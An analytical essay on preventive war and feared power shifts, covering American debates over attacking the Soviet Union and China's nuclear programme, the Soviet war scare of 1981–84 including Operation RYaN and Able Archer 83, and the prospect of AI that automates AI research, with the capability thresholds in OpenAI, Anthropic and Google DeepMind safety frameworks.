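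According to Symington, government officials broadly agreed that the Soviet Union would soon have a dangerous arsenal but disagreed about what Moscow would do with it. The State Department and the CIA doubted that Moscow was likely to use its atomic strength, while others were convinced that it would use any force at hand whenever doing so helped its plans. Nobody took the dispute to the president, and the North Korean invasion of June 1950 largely settled it in favour of the pessimists.

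NSC 68 considered four courses: carrying on as before, retreating to the Western Hemisphere, war, and a rapid build-up of American and allied strength. It recommended the build-up. It rejected preventive war partly because most Americans would find it unacceptable, and partly because atomic bombing alone would probably neither make the Soviet government capitulate nor keep its armies from dominating Europe and Asia. It did call for American forces to be able, if possible, to attack preemptively, before an imminent Soviet blow landed. It also acknowledged that its own policy could frighten Moscow, warning that Soviet leaders might attack rather than accept defeat if the United States were plainly winning the cold war.

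In his 1988 article *A "Wasting Asset"*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that these ideas had a real influence on policy. The asset was the American nuclear lead, which would lose its value as the Soviet arsenal grew. He thought American leaders were cautious in late 1950 because their rearmament had barely begun, and were more willing to take risks by 1953. According to a discussion of his work on H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians, Trachtenberg believes the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars have thought.

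In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the United States had to keep up its deterrent indefinitely, the cost might drive it to war or to dictatorship. Americans would then have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best available moment. Eisenhower was worried about the yearly expense of deterrence, which Powell's model treats as a separate motive for war. The following month he adopted a strategy meant to reduce that expense by relying on the threat of nuclear retaliation. His advisers expected a stalemate in which neither side would want a general war, and they planned for rivalry "over the long pull". In 1954 Eisenhower told a press conference that there were "all sorts of reasons, moral and political and everything else" against preventive war.

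The military reasons for restraint changed over these years. In 1949 American planners thought they had too few bombs to win. By 1954 they had 1,703, but the Soviet Union had tested an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb, and Winston Churchill wrote to Eisenhower that four or five of the latest weapons would obliterate several million people in London. The United States probably had its best opportunity between those dates, and military weakness doesn't fully explain why it held back. Soviet troops could still have occupied much of Western Europe, and allied governments there strongly opposed using the bomb even in Korea. Moral and political objections probably counted for a good deal.

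### Britain, France and China

Britain had been a junior partner in the American wartime bomb project, and its leaders resented losing access when the war ended. They feared having to stand alone against an enemy, as in 1940. They did not fear an American attack, but they worried that the United States, which was harder to hit, might rashly start a war that would destroy Britain. A British bomb might deter the Soviet Union and win Britain some influence in Washington. Britain tested one in October 1952 and had regained close nuclear cooperation with the United States by 1958.

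France moved toward a nuclear weapon in stages between 1952 and 1958, mainly because its governments wanted a voice in decisions that could determine whether the country survived. In September 1958 General de Gaulle proposed that the United States, Britain and France decide jointly on questions of global security. Eisenhower offered regular consultations, which did not satisfy de Gaulle. France first tested a nuclear weapon in February 1960.

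China faced a more direct threat. Mao Zedong authorised a full-scale nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over small islands held by the rival Nationalist government on Taiwan. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, write that he knew it would be hard to offset American nuclear strength but thought even a few weapons would raise China's prestige. Eisenhower did not make clear until March that he was willing to use nuclear weapons over the islands, so that threat cannot explain Mao's decision. A second crisis in 1958, and American nuclear deployments on Taiwan, strengthened Mao's resolve. The Soviet Union helped at first, but its agreement with China began to break down in June 1959, before it had delivered the promised sample bomb.

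All three countries had an ally with nuclear weapons when they decided to build their own. American officials expected India or Japan to be next. In 1961 the State Department's head of policy planning suggested encouraging India to test a bomb before China did. Secretary of State Dean Rusk rejected the idea, calling it the start of "a jungle path from which I see no exit".

### American planning against China's bomb

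The United States had 29,463 warheads in 1964, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). China had none until October of that year. Even so, in January 1963 President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act.

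In April the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a long list of ways to coerce China. It included sabotage, blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air attacks on nuclear sites, and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, a hawkish officer, wrote in his covering note that overt military force was unrealistic. He warned that acting alone would carry a strong risk of escalation, whereas Soviet cooperation might persuade China to give in quickly.

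Kennedy tried to get Soviet cooperation against China's nuclear programme. Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May, without success. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against the programme himself or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He said a bomb would make China more restrained, because the countries without one shouted the loudest.

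Washington then considered other options. William Foster, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, remembered Kennedy wondering aloud about an "anonymous airplane" that could take out the Chinese facilities. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) describes a document showing that Foster had himself raised the idea of an "accidental drop". In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, came to Washington and proposed a commando raid. Taiwan had its own reason to press for action, because a Chinese bomb would probably end its hopes of retaking the mainland. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to the nuclear complex at Baotou without being shot down. The CIA nevertheless kept studying a raid. The Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing in December, but it needed so many flights that they suggested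 looking into a nuclear attack instead.

Some of this became public that autumn, when the columnist Stewart Alsop wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that Kennedy and his closest advisers had agreed in principle to stop China from getting the bomb by whatever means. He called the military problem technically easy.

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's policy planning staff, was the first civilian official to analyse in detail what a Chinese bomb would change and what an attack to prevent one would achieve. In October 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of power in Asia for the indefinite future. China would remain far more vulnerable to the United States than the United States was to China, so its leaders would probably use nuclear weapons only if the mainland came under serious attack. He expected some political damage, because China's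 neighbours might feel pressure to accommodate China, but he thought American reassurance could limit the damage.

In April 1964 Johnson assessed how an attack might be carried out. He judged that bombing would take too many flights, and that a team of 100 saboteurs from Taiwan could badly damage a site but not destroy it. Even a successful attack would delay China by only perhaps four or five years, after which it would probably have underground facilities and better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson also warned that American intelligence might not have found all the targets.

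He was right about that, and his own study had the same problem. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium and thought they had found the reactor at Baotou, but there was no such reactor there. The first bomb used enriched uranium. The plant at Lanzhou had been producing suitable material since January 1964, while Johnson was describing it as "incomplete and possibly incompleteable", and a raid on Baotou alone would have left it intact.

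On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided it was better to let China test than to attack it unilaterally and without provocation. They left open the options of attacking if war broke out for other reasons and of approaching Moscow again. Johnson agreed the same day. On 25 September, Bundy raised the matter again with the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, who took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance for either of their countries. China tested on 16 October.

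### Why no attack came

Bundy later dismissed the discussions under Kennedy as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson show that there was plenty of planning, although this doesn't prove that Kennedy would have ordered an attack. Some historians doubt that he had a definite military operation in mind when he sent Harriman to Moscow.

Burr and Richelson say that the Soviet refusal effectively settled the matter in 1964. The refusal clearly mattered, because nearly every version of the plan looked less dangerous with Soviet help. But ten days before Dobrynin turned Bundy down, President Johnson had already ruled out an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, so he must have had other reasons too.

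The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) credits the work of Robert Johnson, which impressed Rusk and led one White House official to conclude that there was less incentive to attack. President Johnson received a short summary around the beginning of May 1964, but nothing on the surviving White House copy of the April study indicates that he or Bundy read it. Bundy still leaned towards preventive action after the study arrived. The study may have mattered most because it gave reluctant officials a respectable argument for doing nothing.

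The presidential election of November 1964 may also have discouraged an attack. Lyndon Johnson was campaigning as the candidate of peace against the hawkish Barry Goldwater, and bombing China would have been awkward. But he also refused to attack after he won, when Taiwan was demanding it and some of his own officials were still interested. Burr and Richelson give most weight to his determination to avoid a war with China, which also shaped how he fought in Vietnam. This explains his restraint before and after the election better than the campaign does.

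American estimates of when China would test a nuclear weapon changed a good deal between 1963 and 1964, but officials still expected much the same capability, a few crude bombs and no missiles able to reach the United States. They disagreed about how much this mattered. Kennedy believed a Chinese bomb would upset the politics of the whole world, while Robert Johnson thought the United States could live with it. George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected to the calmer view, arguing that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China.

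The Soviet Union later feared the Chinese arsenal more than the United States did. In August 1969, while Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their common border, Moscow threatened to act against China's nuclear facilities. It is unclear whether Moscow meant to carry out the threat.

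## The Soviet fear of a first strike, 1981 to 1984

In the early 1980s, some Soviet leaders feared that the United States was preparing to destroy the Soviet Union in a surprise attack, even though their country had thousands of strategic nuclear weapons. No attack was coming, but the Soviet government ordered its spies to look for preparations, and they regularly sent home alarming reports.

The fullest American study of the episode is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board read hundreds of documents, interviewed American and British officials, and concluded that the fear was genuine. But it had little access to Soviet records, and censors removed many details of its sources before the study's release in 2015. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020), used the archives of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance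 in Eastern Europe, and reached a much less alarming conclusion.

### Fewer minutes of warning

The Soviet nuclear force was more vulnerable to a surprise attack than its number of warheads suggested. About 95% of the missiles in silos could launch within minutes, but no bombers stood ready to take off and only 15 to 18% of the missile submarines were usually at sea. Probably no more than three political leaders could authorise a launch. Soviet planners had long assumed that a nuclear war would grow out of a crisis, which would give them several days to prepare. An attack without a preceding crisis might catch most of the submarines and bombers at their bases and kill the leaders who could order a response.

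The Soviet Union spent years improving its warning system. By 1983, new radars and satellites gave it about 30 minutes' notice of missiles launched from the United States and a little over 15 minutes' notice of missiles launched from submarines. Then NATO, the Western alliance, began to deploy American Pershing II missiles in West Germany. By Soviet calculations, these cut the warning time for Moscow to about eight minutes, less than before the improvements began. The Advisory Board points out that the Pershing II had a range of 1,800 kilometres and could not reach Moscow from its West German bases. Warsaw Pact sources put its range at 2,500 kilometres, almost 40% too high, and said its warhead could penetrate the ground to reach a bunker.

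The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) caused a different kind of worry because nobody knew whether it would work. President Reagan announced it on 23 March 1983 as a programme to develop a shield against ballistic missiles, using weapons on the ground and in space. Four days later, according to a CIA history of the war scare, Soviet leader Yuri Andropov accused the United States of preparing a first strike.

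According to Miles, the Soviets feared that two accurate new American missiles, the MX and the Trident D-5, would destroy most Soviet weapons before they could launch, and that SDI would then stop the few that were left. A defence far too weak to stop a full Soviet attack might be good enough to stop such a reduced one. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko later told his American counterpart that the threat was "clear almost to the point of being primitive". But the threat was still in the future. Reagan himself guessed that SDI might take twenty years or more to develop, and Warsaw Pact analysts accepted that in 1983 each side could still destroy the other.

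Andropov described the danger differently to different audiences. In May 1981, as head of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, he told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. Two months later he told the head of the Stasi, the East German security service, that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted enough military superiority to "declare checkmate against us without starting a war". This fear of losing without a war is close to the one Fearon attributes to declining states. A search for signs of a surprise attack addressed only the fear of a first strike.

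### What KGB officers had to report

The search was called Operation RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYaN in documents that add a word for "surprise". Andropov gave a new KGB unit until November 1981 to send its first instructions abroad, and some officers thought the rush led to badly designed questions. In February 1983 Moscow sent a fuller directive to KGB stations in NATO countries. Moscow estimated that seven to ten days would pass between a preliminary Western decision to attack and the attack itself, so officers would have only that long to detect signs of the decision.

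Some of the indicators were sensible, since a government about to start a nuclear war might well service its missiles more often, issue protective suits to its troops or destroy documents at its embassies. But the KGB also wanted to know about full car parks at government buildings, secretaries' arrival times, officials who left dinners abruptly, blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums that closed to move their collections. Many of these come from a November 1984 catalogue, which the Wilson Center Digital Archive has published in translation. The Advisory Board adds movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings in the United States, and surveillance of British banks, post offices and slaughterhouses.

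In London, none of the KGB's political officers who worked on RYaN believed that an attack was close. They sent alarming reports anyway because the rules required a report every two weeks, even when they had found nothing new. They looked for items on Moscow's list and sent any they found without explaining the context or, as was normal in the KGB, naming the source. One officer read about a local campaign for blood donors. Blood drives were on the list, so the station reported it, and in March 1984 Moscow praised the report as especially interesting. That month the station also sent a top-priority cable, marked as strategically important, about a cruise missile exercise at the Greenham Common air base that it had learned of from a British newspaper.

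Even honest reports could add to Moscow's fear. A blood drive is evidence of a coming war only if it is more likely before a war than at other times, and the reports did not help Moscow judge whether it was. The Warsaw Pact services eventually settled on 292 indicators. Suppose each had a 5% chance of appearing in any fortnight for innocent reasons. A peaceful fortnight would then produce about fifteen signs of war. Moscow asked for more reports because it was anxious, which gave it more reasons to worry.

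American agencies may have worsened the Soviet fear of a first strike. The FBI noted that some double agents had given the Soviets genuine-looking material about military programmes that they could take as evidence of plans for such a strike.

### The score

According to the Advisory Board, the KGB also tried to measure the danger with a computer model it had built in the 1970s to compare Soviet and American power. Military and economic specialists supplied many thousands of weighted inputs, including details of the Soviet budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. About 200 employees kept the model up to date, and the Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Union, reportedly received results once a month.

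The model assigned a fixed value of 100 to the combined economic, military and political power of the United States. The Soviet figures that writers usually quote, 60, 45 and 40, all appear in the Advisory Board's review. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, although they would have preferred 70 for a margin of safety. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. At 40 the position would become critical, and below that the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

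The review also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would attack within a few weeks of its score falling below 40, but censors have removed the source. The Board found no sign that the model was connected to military plans or that the Politburo had made its own plans based on the score. The KGB's analysts treated 40 as a danger line, but there is no good evidence that falling below it would have started a war.

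Even so, relying on the number led to some bad reasoning. The analysts assumed from the start that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority. The model could measure only relative power, but because of this assumption, they read a falling score as evidence about American intentions. The United States had held a far greater nuclear lead in the early 1950s and had not attacked, which was a reason to doubt the assumption. Using a threshold also made a slow decline, which might have justified years of diplomacy or economic reform, look like an emergency. An attack ordered because the score had dropped would have been preventive, but the analysts could describe it as preemptive because they took the drop as a sign that the Americans would soon strike.

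The score was much less precise than it looked. The specialists reportedly chose the inputs by asking what had been decisive in the Second World War, when industry and manpower mattered enormously. But in a nuclear standoff, a country with a stagnant economy can still retaliate, and a single score for national power leaves out this second-strike capability. American analysts who later ran a similar simulation estimated that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its military objectives required. That would have been a serious failure for a war plan, but about 1,500 warheads would still have destroyed the United States as a functioning country. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff and one of the most vocal in warning about the American threat, wrote in September 1983 that the defender would always have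 enough weapons left to do "unacceptable damage".

Miles doubts that RYaN's computers mattered much at the time. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that the central decisions about the project "have yet to be taken". The project belonged to a research institute, and the services were still arguing about which indicators to include. This is hard to reconcile with monthly reports to the Politburo. The older model for comparing national power may already have been running while the larger system for processing indicators was still being developed, but the evidence is inconclusive. KGB officers were collecting indicators by 1983, whether or not a computer could analyze them.

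### From Moscow to Prague, London and Washington

The fear spread to the Soviet Union's allies through orders from the top. Early in 1981 Andropov pressed the Czechoslovak interior minister, Jaromír Obzina, to join the search for signs of an American surprise attack, and when the response disappointed him he went to Prague to complain. Obzina then told the Czechoslovak leadership in an emotional talk that the attack would come sooner or later, and his ministry issued a top-priority directive. The KGB later ranked Czechoslovakia's contribution second only to its own and called the Czechoslovak reporting on the American emergency management agency "priceless". Under this arrangement, Moscow risked mistaking its own fear, repeated by an eager ally, for independent confirmation.

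East Germany cooperated with more reservations. A Stasi (1984) memorandum records talks about RYaN in August 1984 between KGB experts and Markus Wolf, the Stasi's foreign intelligence chief. Wolf called the project a "burdensome waste of time" in his memoirs. Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, complained that the list of warning signs was too narrow.

The West learned of the Soviet fear mainly through Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for the British. He told them that Moscow was growing paranoid about Western behaviour, and the British Foreign Office took the warning seriously. In the spring of 1984 the British ambassador in Washington raised the matter with Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official. The conversation went badly because the ambassador did not know the details well, and the official who briefed Eagleburger gave him a sceptical account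 intended, as he later put it, to "discourage the British". Some Americans suspected that London was using the story to make Reagan soften his language and delay the new missiles.

In December 1983 the CIA had already concluded that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'", according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group that campaigns for the release of government records. In May 1984 the American intelligence agencies jointly declared that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They repeated this in August, although they admitted that they knew little about how the Kremlin made decisions. The theory that Moscow was exaggerating was reasonable, since a war scare helped its loud campaign against the Pershing missiles, but Soviet leaders could exploit a fear that they also felt.

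The Advisory Board objected most to the certainty of these judgements. It thought analysts should have set out several explanations and considered how likely each was and what could happen if they wrongly rejected it. The United States would lose little by treating a fake fear as real, but if it dismissed a real fear as propaganda, an ordinary military exercise could become dangerous. The full version of Gordievsky's account did not circulate in Washington until October 1985, after he had escaped from Moscow.

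### Able Archer

NATO held such an exercise, Able Archer 83, from 7 to 11 November 1983. It was the last in a series of autumn exercises, and its purpose was to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet forces had invaded Western Europe and used chemical weapons. NATO responded with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities, and when these failed to stop the advance, it launched an all-out attack.

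NATO's annual Able Archer exercise had some new features in 1983. Headquarters used new message procedures, and forces moved on paper from normal readiness through several stages of alert. According to the Advisory Board, some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The exercise rehearsed nuclear consultations, which the KGB's February 1983 directive had identified as a probable stage in NATO's preparations for an attack.

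Some Soviet forces took precautions. Helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Soviet commanders suspended nearly all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat, and put some aircraft on round-the-clock alert. The Soviet Union flew more than 36 reconnaissance missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archer exercises. On 8 or 9 November Moscow told KGB stations in Western Europe to report on an increased alert at American bases.

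Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, learned that Soviet air units had raised their readiness. He recommended against responding. He did not know about the war scare, and the Board called his advice fortunate but ill-informed. A real American alert would have been the kind of sign Soviet intelligence was looking for.

When the Board's review became public, the National Security Archive (2015) said it showed that the war scare "was real". The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), by the agency historian Benjamin Fischer, had reached the same conclusion. Miles quotes books that go further, claiming that the exercise took the world to "the very brink of nuclear war" and that Soviet leaders prepared to strike first. He rejects these claims, as do the historians Mark Kramer, Vojtech Mastny, Beatrice Heuser and Raymond Garthoff, and Gordon Barrass, a former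 British intelligence official.

The sceptics' best evidence concerns the top of the Soviet government. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting on 2 September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, but it held none during Able Archer, and its next two meetings dealt mainly with domestic affairs. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise never came to his attention. Andropov was too ill to appear in public, but his bodyguards remembered no emergency visits to his bedside. The Soviet military listened to NATO's nuclear release channels and believed it would recognise a real order. The Stasi also had a spy at NATO headquarters, who saw no sign of preparations for war.

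Miles also relies on some weaker evidence. The Czechoslovak military report that treats the exercise as routine dates from 1984, when everyone knew it had ended harmlessly. The East German document that he cites for the same point is nominally about a related exercise. Several of his witnesses were senior officers recalling events decades later. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev insisted in 1991 that nobody had considered war imminent, yet the Advisory Board has a report of him saying in 1984 that it was. Even the end of the Soviet alert is in dispute. Miles puts it on 9 November, just as the exercise turned to nuclear weapons, and argues that frightened leaders would not have relaxed then. The Board says only that it seemed to be over by 11 November, when the exercise itself finished. (Barrass also got the starting date of the exercise wrong, according to a letter reprinted in Unredacted's *Able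 Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017).)

The claim that Soviet leaders nearly launched a nuclear attack depends heavily on Gordievsky, who was in London and could not see what they were deciding. Nobody has found the telegram he described. The evidence that Soviet air units took precautions is much better, and is enough to make the episode worrying. The Board admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was "difficult to gauge", and it found no sign of the large-scale mobilisation that would normally come before a major war. It seems most likely that some commanders prepared for a small chance of attack while their political leaders paid little attention. That was still risky, because each side was watching the other's readiness and knew little about the reasons for it.

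### The fear changes its object

Soviet forces became quicker to fire during these years. In 1980, submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours of an order. Sometime between 1982 and 1985, they became able to do it in 20 minutes. This made them harder to destroy in a surprise attack but also left less time to discover that a warning was false. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided at once that it was a false alarm, and his superiors in Moscow agreed. Miles takes this as evidence that they did not expect an attack, but it may also show how much depended on Petrov's judgement.

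The fear of a surprise attack began to fade in the second half of 1984. The attack had not come, and the search had apparently produced no solid evidence of one. Two of the most alarmed leaders were also soon gone. Ogarkov lost his post in September, and the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, died in December. The leadership was calming down even though the computer's score had fallen to 45, closer than ever to the danger line. This is another reason to doubt that the score determined Soviet policy.

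KGB officers returning to London from Moscow in mid-1984 reported that the main strategic worry was now an American technological breakthrough, and by the end of the year scientific intelligence had the same priority as RYaN. In November the Politburo agreed to resume arms talks, and the Advisory Board lists concern about breakthroughs in space weapons among the likely reasons it reconsidered its policy. But RYaN was still third on the KGB's list of priorities in 1989, and the KGB closed it only in late 1991, about a month before the Soviet Union collapsed.

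## AI systems that do AI research, 2025 to 2026

AI that does AI research is harder for a rival to assess than the specific forces governments feared in the past, such as Russia's army in 1914 or America's missiles in 1983, because its first product is better AI. A new missile changes one part of the military balance, and a rival can count the missiles and look for a way to counter them, but faster research could improve missiles, submarine detection, code-breaking and the economy that pays for them, in an order nobody could predict.

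Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, addresses this danger in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only for AI that could do this in AI research, partly because faster AI research could by itself bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

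If a rival waits to react until it sees a new weapon, the lead that produced it may already be large. In Powell's model, bargaining breaks down when too much power shifts in a single period. Automated research is the most plausible way for AI to cause a shift that fast.

### The feedback loop

To build a leading AI model, engineers write the code and run the training, while researchers decide which experiments to try and interpret the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company is handing more and more of both kinds of work to Claude.

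Coding was the first part of AI research to shift to AI systems. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Claude also runs experiments. Anthropic tests each new model on the same task, making code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The size of these gains depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so they are weak evidence about the speed of real training runs and better evidence of how the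 models compare.

A model that can run experiments may also be able to design them. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

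Developers can use anything such agents discover to build the next model, which then writes better code and runs better experiments. If AI could do every step, including choosing what to work on, researchers would call the process recursive self-improvement. Anthropic said in June that this had not happened and was not inevitable.

How much of the loop AI can take over depends partly on how long it can work without help. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, cites estimates from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, of the longest tasks that models complete about half the time. METR measures the tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. The figure was about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

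Suppose that a rival country is six months behind the leader, that both are progressing at the same pace, and that AI then speeds up the leader's research tenfold. Over the next six months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace, while the rival makes half a year's progress. The gap grows from six months to five years. In general, a leader that starts L years ahead and then moves s times as fast for T years, while the rival keeps to the old pace, ends up L + (s − 1)T years ahead. If the speed-up were twofold instead of tenfold, the gap after six months would be only one year.

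However, the rival may not stay at its old pace. After six months it reaches the level where the leader's progress took off, and if the same methods work for it, its research speeds up tenfold too. It is still six months behind by the calendar. If the leader's burst has ended by then, over the next half-year the rival can cut the gap back to six months of ordinary progress. So even a rival that expects to catch up has reason to fear the few months, compared with the two or three years Moltke thought he had, when the leader is far enough ahead to do something the rival cannot later undo.

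### What could slow it down

Nobody has observed a tenfold speed-up, and there are good reasons to doubt that AI could sustain one. When one part of a process gets faster, the other parts limit the overall speed-up, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 64% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.6. To make the whole project ten times faster, AI would have to cut its total time by 90%, including the time people spend waiting for results. At Anthropic, Claude already produces so much code that human review has become a new bottleneck.

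Experiments take time even when AI systems design them. Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and a large number of AI researchers would have to share the same chips. Anthropic expects the supply of computing power to determine the pace of progress in a fully automated laboratory. More computing power requires chip factories, power stations and grid connections, and AI cannot yet speed up their construction.

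Research also tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out. Suppose a new generation of models takes twelve months to develop and each generation needs 50% more work than the one before. If each generation also makes research twice as fast, the next takes nine months (12 × 1.5 ÷ 2) and the one after that less than seven, so progress keeps accelerating. If each generation makes research only 40% faster, the next takes almost thirteen months, and progress slows down even though AI is helping more than ever. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on how quickly research gets harder and how much each generation speeds it up, and nobody has measured either well.

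*An apple picking model for AI R&D* distinguishes shallow improvements from deep ones. One of its examples is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Muon, a new optimisation method that came from original human research, cut the time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Contestants have credited AI systems with helping on four recent improvements. In another case, an AI method improved on the best human version of a piece of code used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, by more than 15%. Expert engineers described its strategy as much like that of the best people, "but executed better". If AI is good mainly at this sort of refinement, it could use up the available refinements quickly and then stall. Anthropic's answer is that deep ideas arrive years apart and that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing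 it. That is fair about the recent past, but it doesn't cover what happens once AI has done most of the fixing.

A rival can also steal or copy what the leader has made. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A rival that stole a model would get the results of the leader's research without the years of work, but would soon fall behind again if it had much less computing power. Anthropic recommends that any company whose AI reaches the research threshold be secure enough to keep out even well-funded attackers. It says it will pursue ambitious security projects but does not promise to meet that standard alone.

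A rival can use a public model to help build a competing one, so copying does not always require theft. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a June document in which Anthropic said it had made its new model less effective at helping people develop frontier AI. Anthropic did not tell the affected users at first, but later backed away from the secrecy.

Even a large lead in AI would take time to become military power. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even the most brilliant idea still has to get through procurement and production. The exceptions are software capabilities, such as finding flaws in computer systems, and a worried government would probably look at those first.

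### Where the companies draw the line

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that sets a capability threshold for AI systems that do AI research. The companies wrote these frameworks to decide when their own models need stronger safeguards, but a foreign government can also learn from their announcements about these thresholds how far each company thinks it has come.

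OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two capability levels. A model is "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until it has reduced the risks sufficiently. It requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if it never plans a release, and so accepts that a model could be dangerous while still inside the company.

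In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that he expected to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. But outsiders have little way to check how close the company is. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay from May 2026, notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5 lists outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. The essay also criticises OpenAI for not explaining how to recognise a superhuman research scientist, given that AI is already superhuman at some narrow research tasks.

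Google DeepMind has one threshold for accelerating AI development and another for automating it. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reached the first if it had sped up development substantially beyond historical rates, and the second if it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a roughly comparable cost. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, a leading model of autumn 2026, lists both as not reached. FutureSearch estimated about a 30% chance that Google would report crossing a threshold by late 2027.

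Anthropic's current threshold can be met in two ways. The first is that Claude becomes able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than making each researcher twice as productive. AI progress compounds, so if computing power and efficiency together improve by a factor of 9 in a normal year, doubling the rate would mean improving them by a factor of 81 in a year.

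The company became less sure during 2026 that its models fell short of the threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Its models had reached the top of most relevant tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. In August the company said it had still not seen progress double but was "less confident" than before, SiliconANGLE reported.

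On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two new versions of its model, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again put the model below the threshold. In early November, the prospectus for the company's stock market listing said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, a day after saying that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the explanation that Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that the statement about Mythos 5.2 and the amended prospectus can both be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the company's research is heading.

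The distinction is only limited reassurance to a rival government. Germany's generals were also reacting to a forecast, and the AI forecast came from the party whose power was growing.

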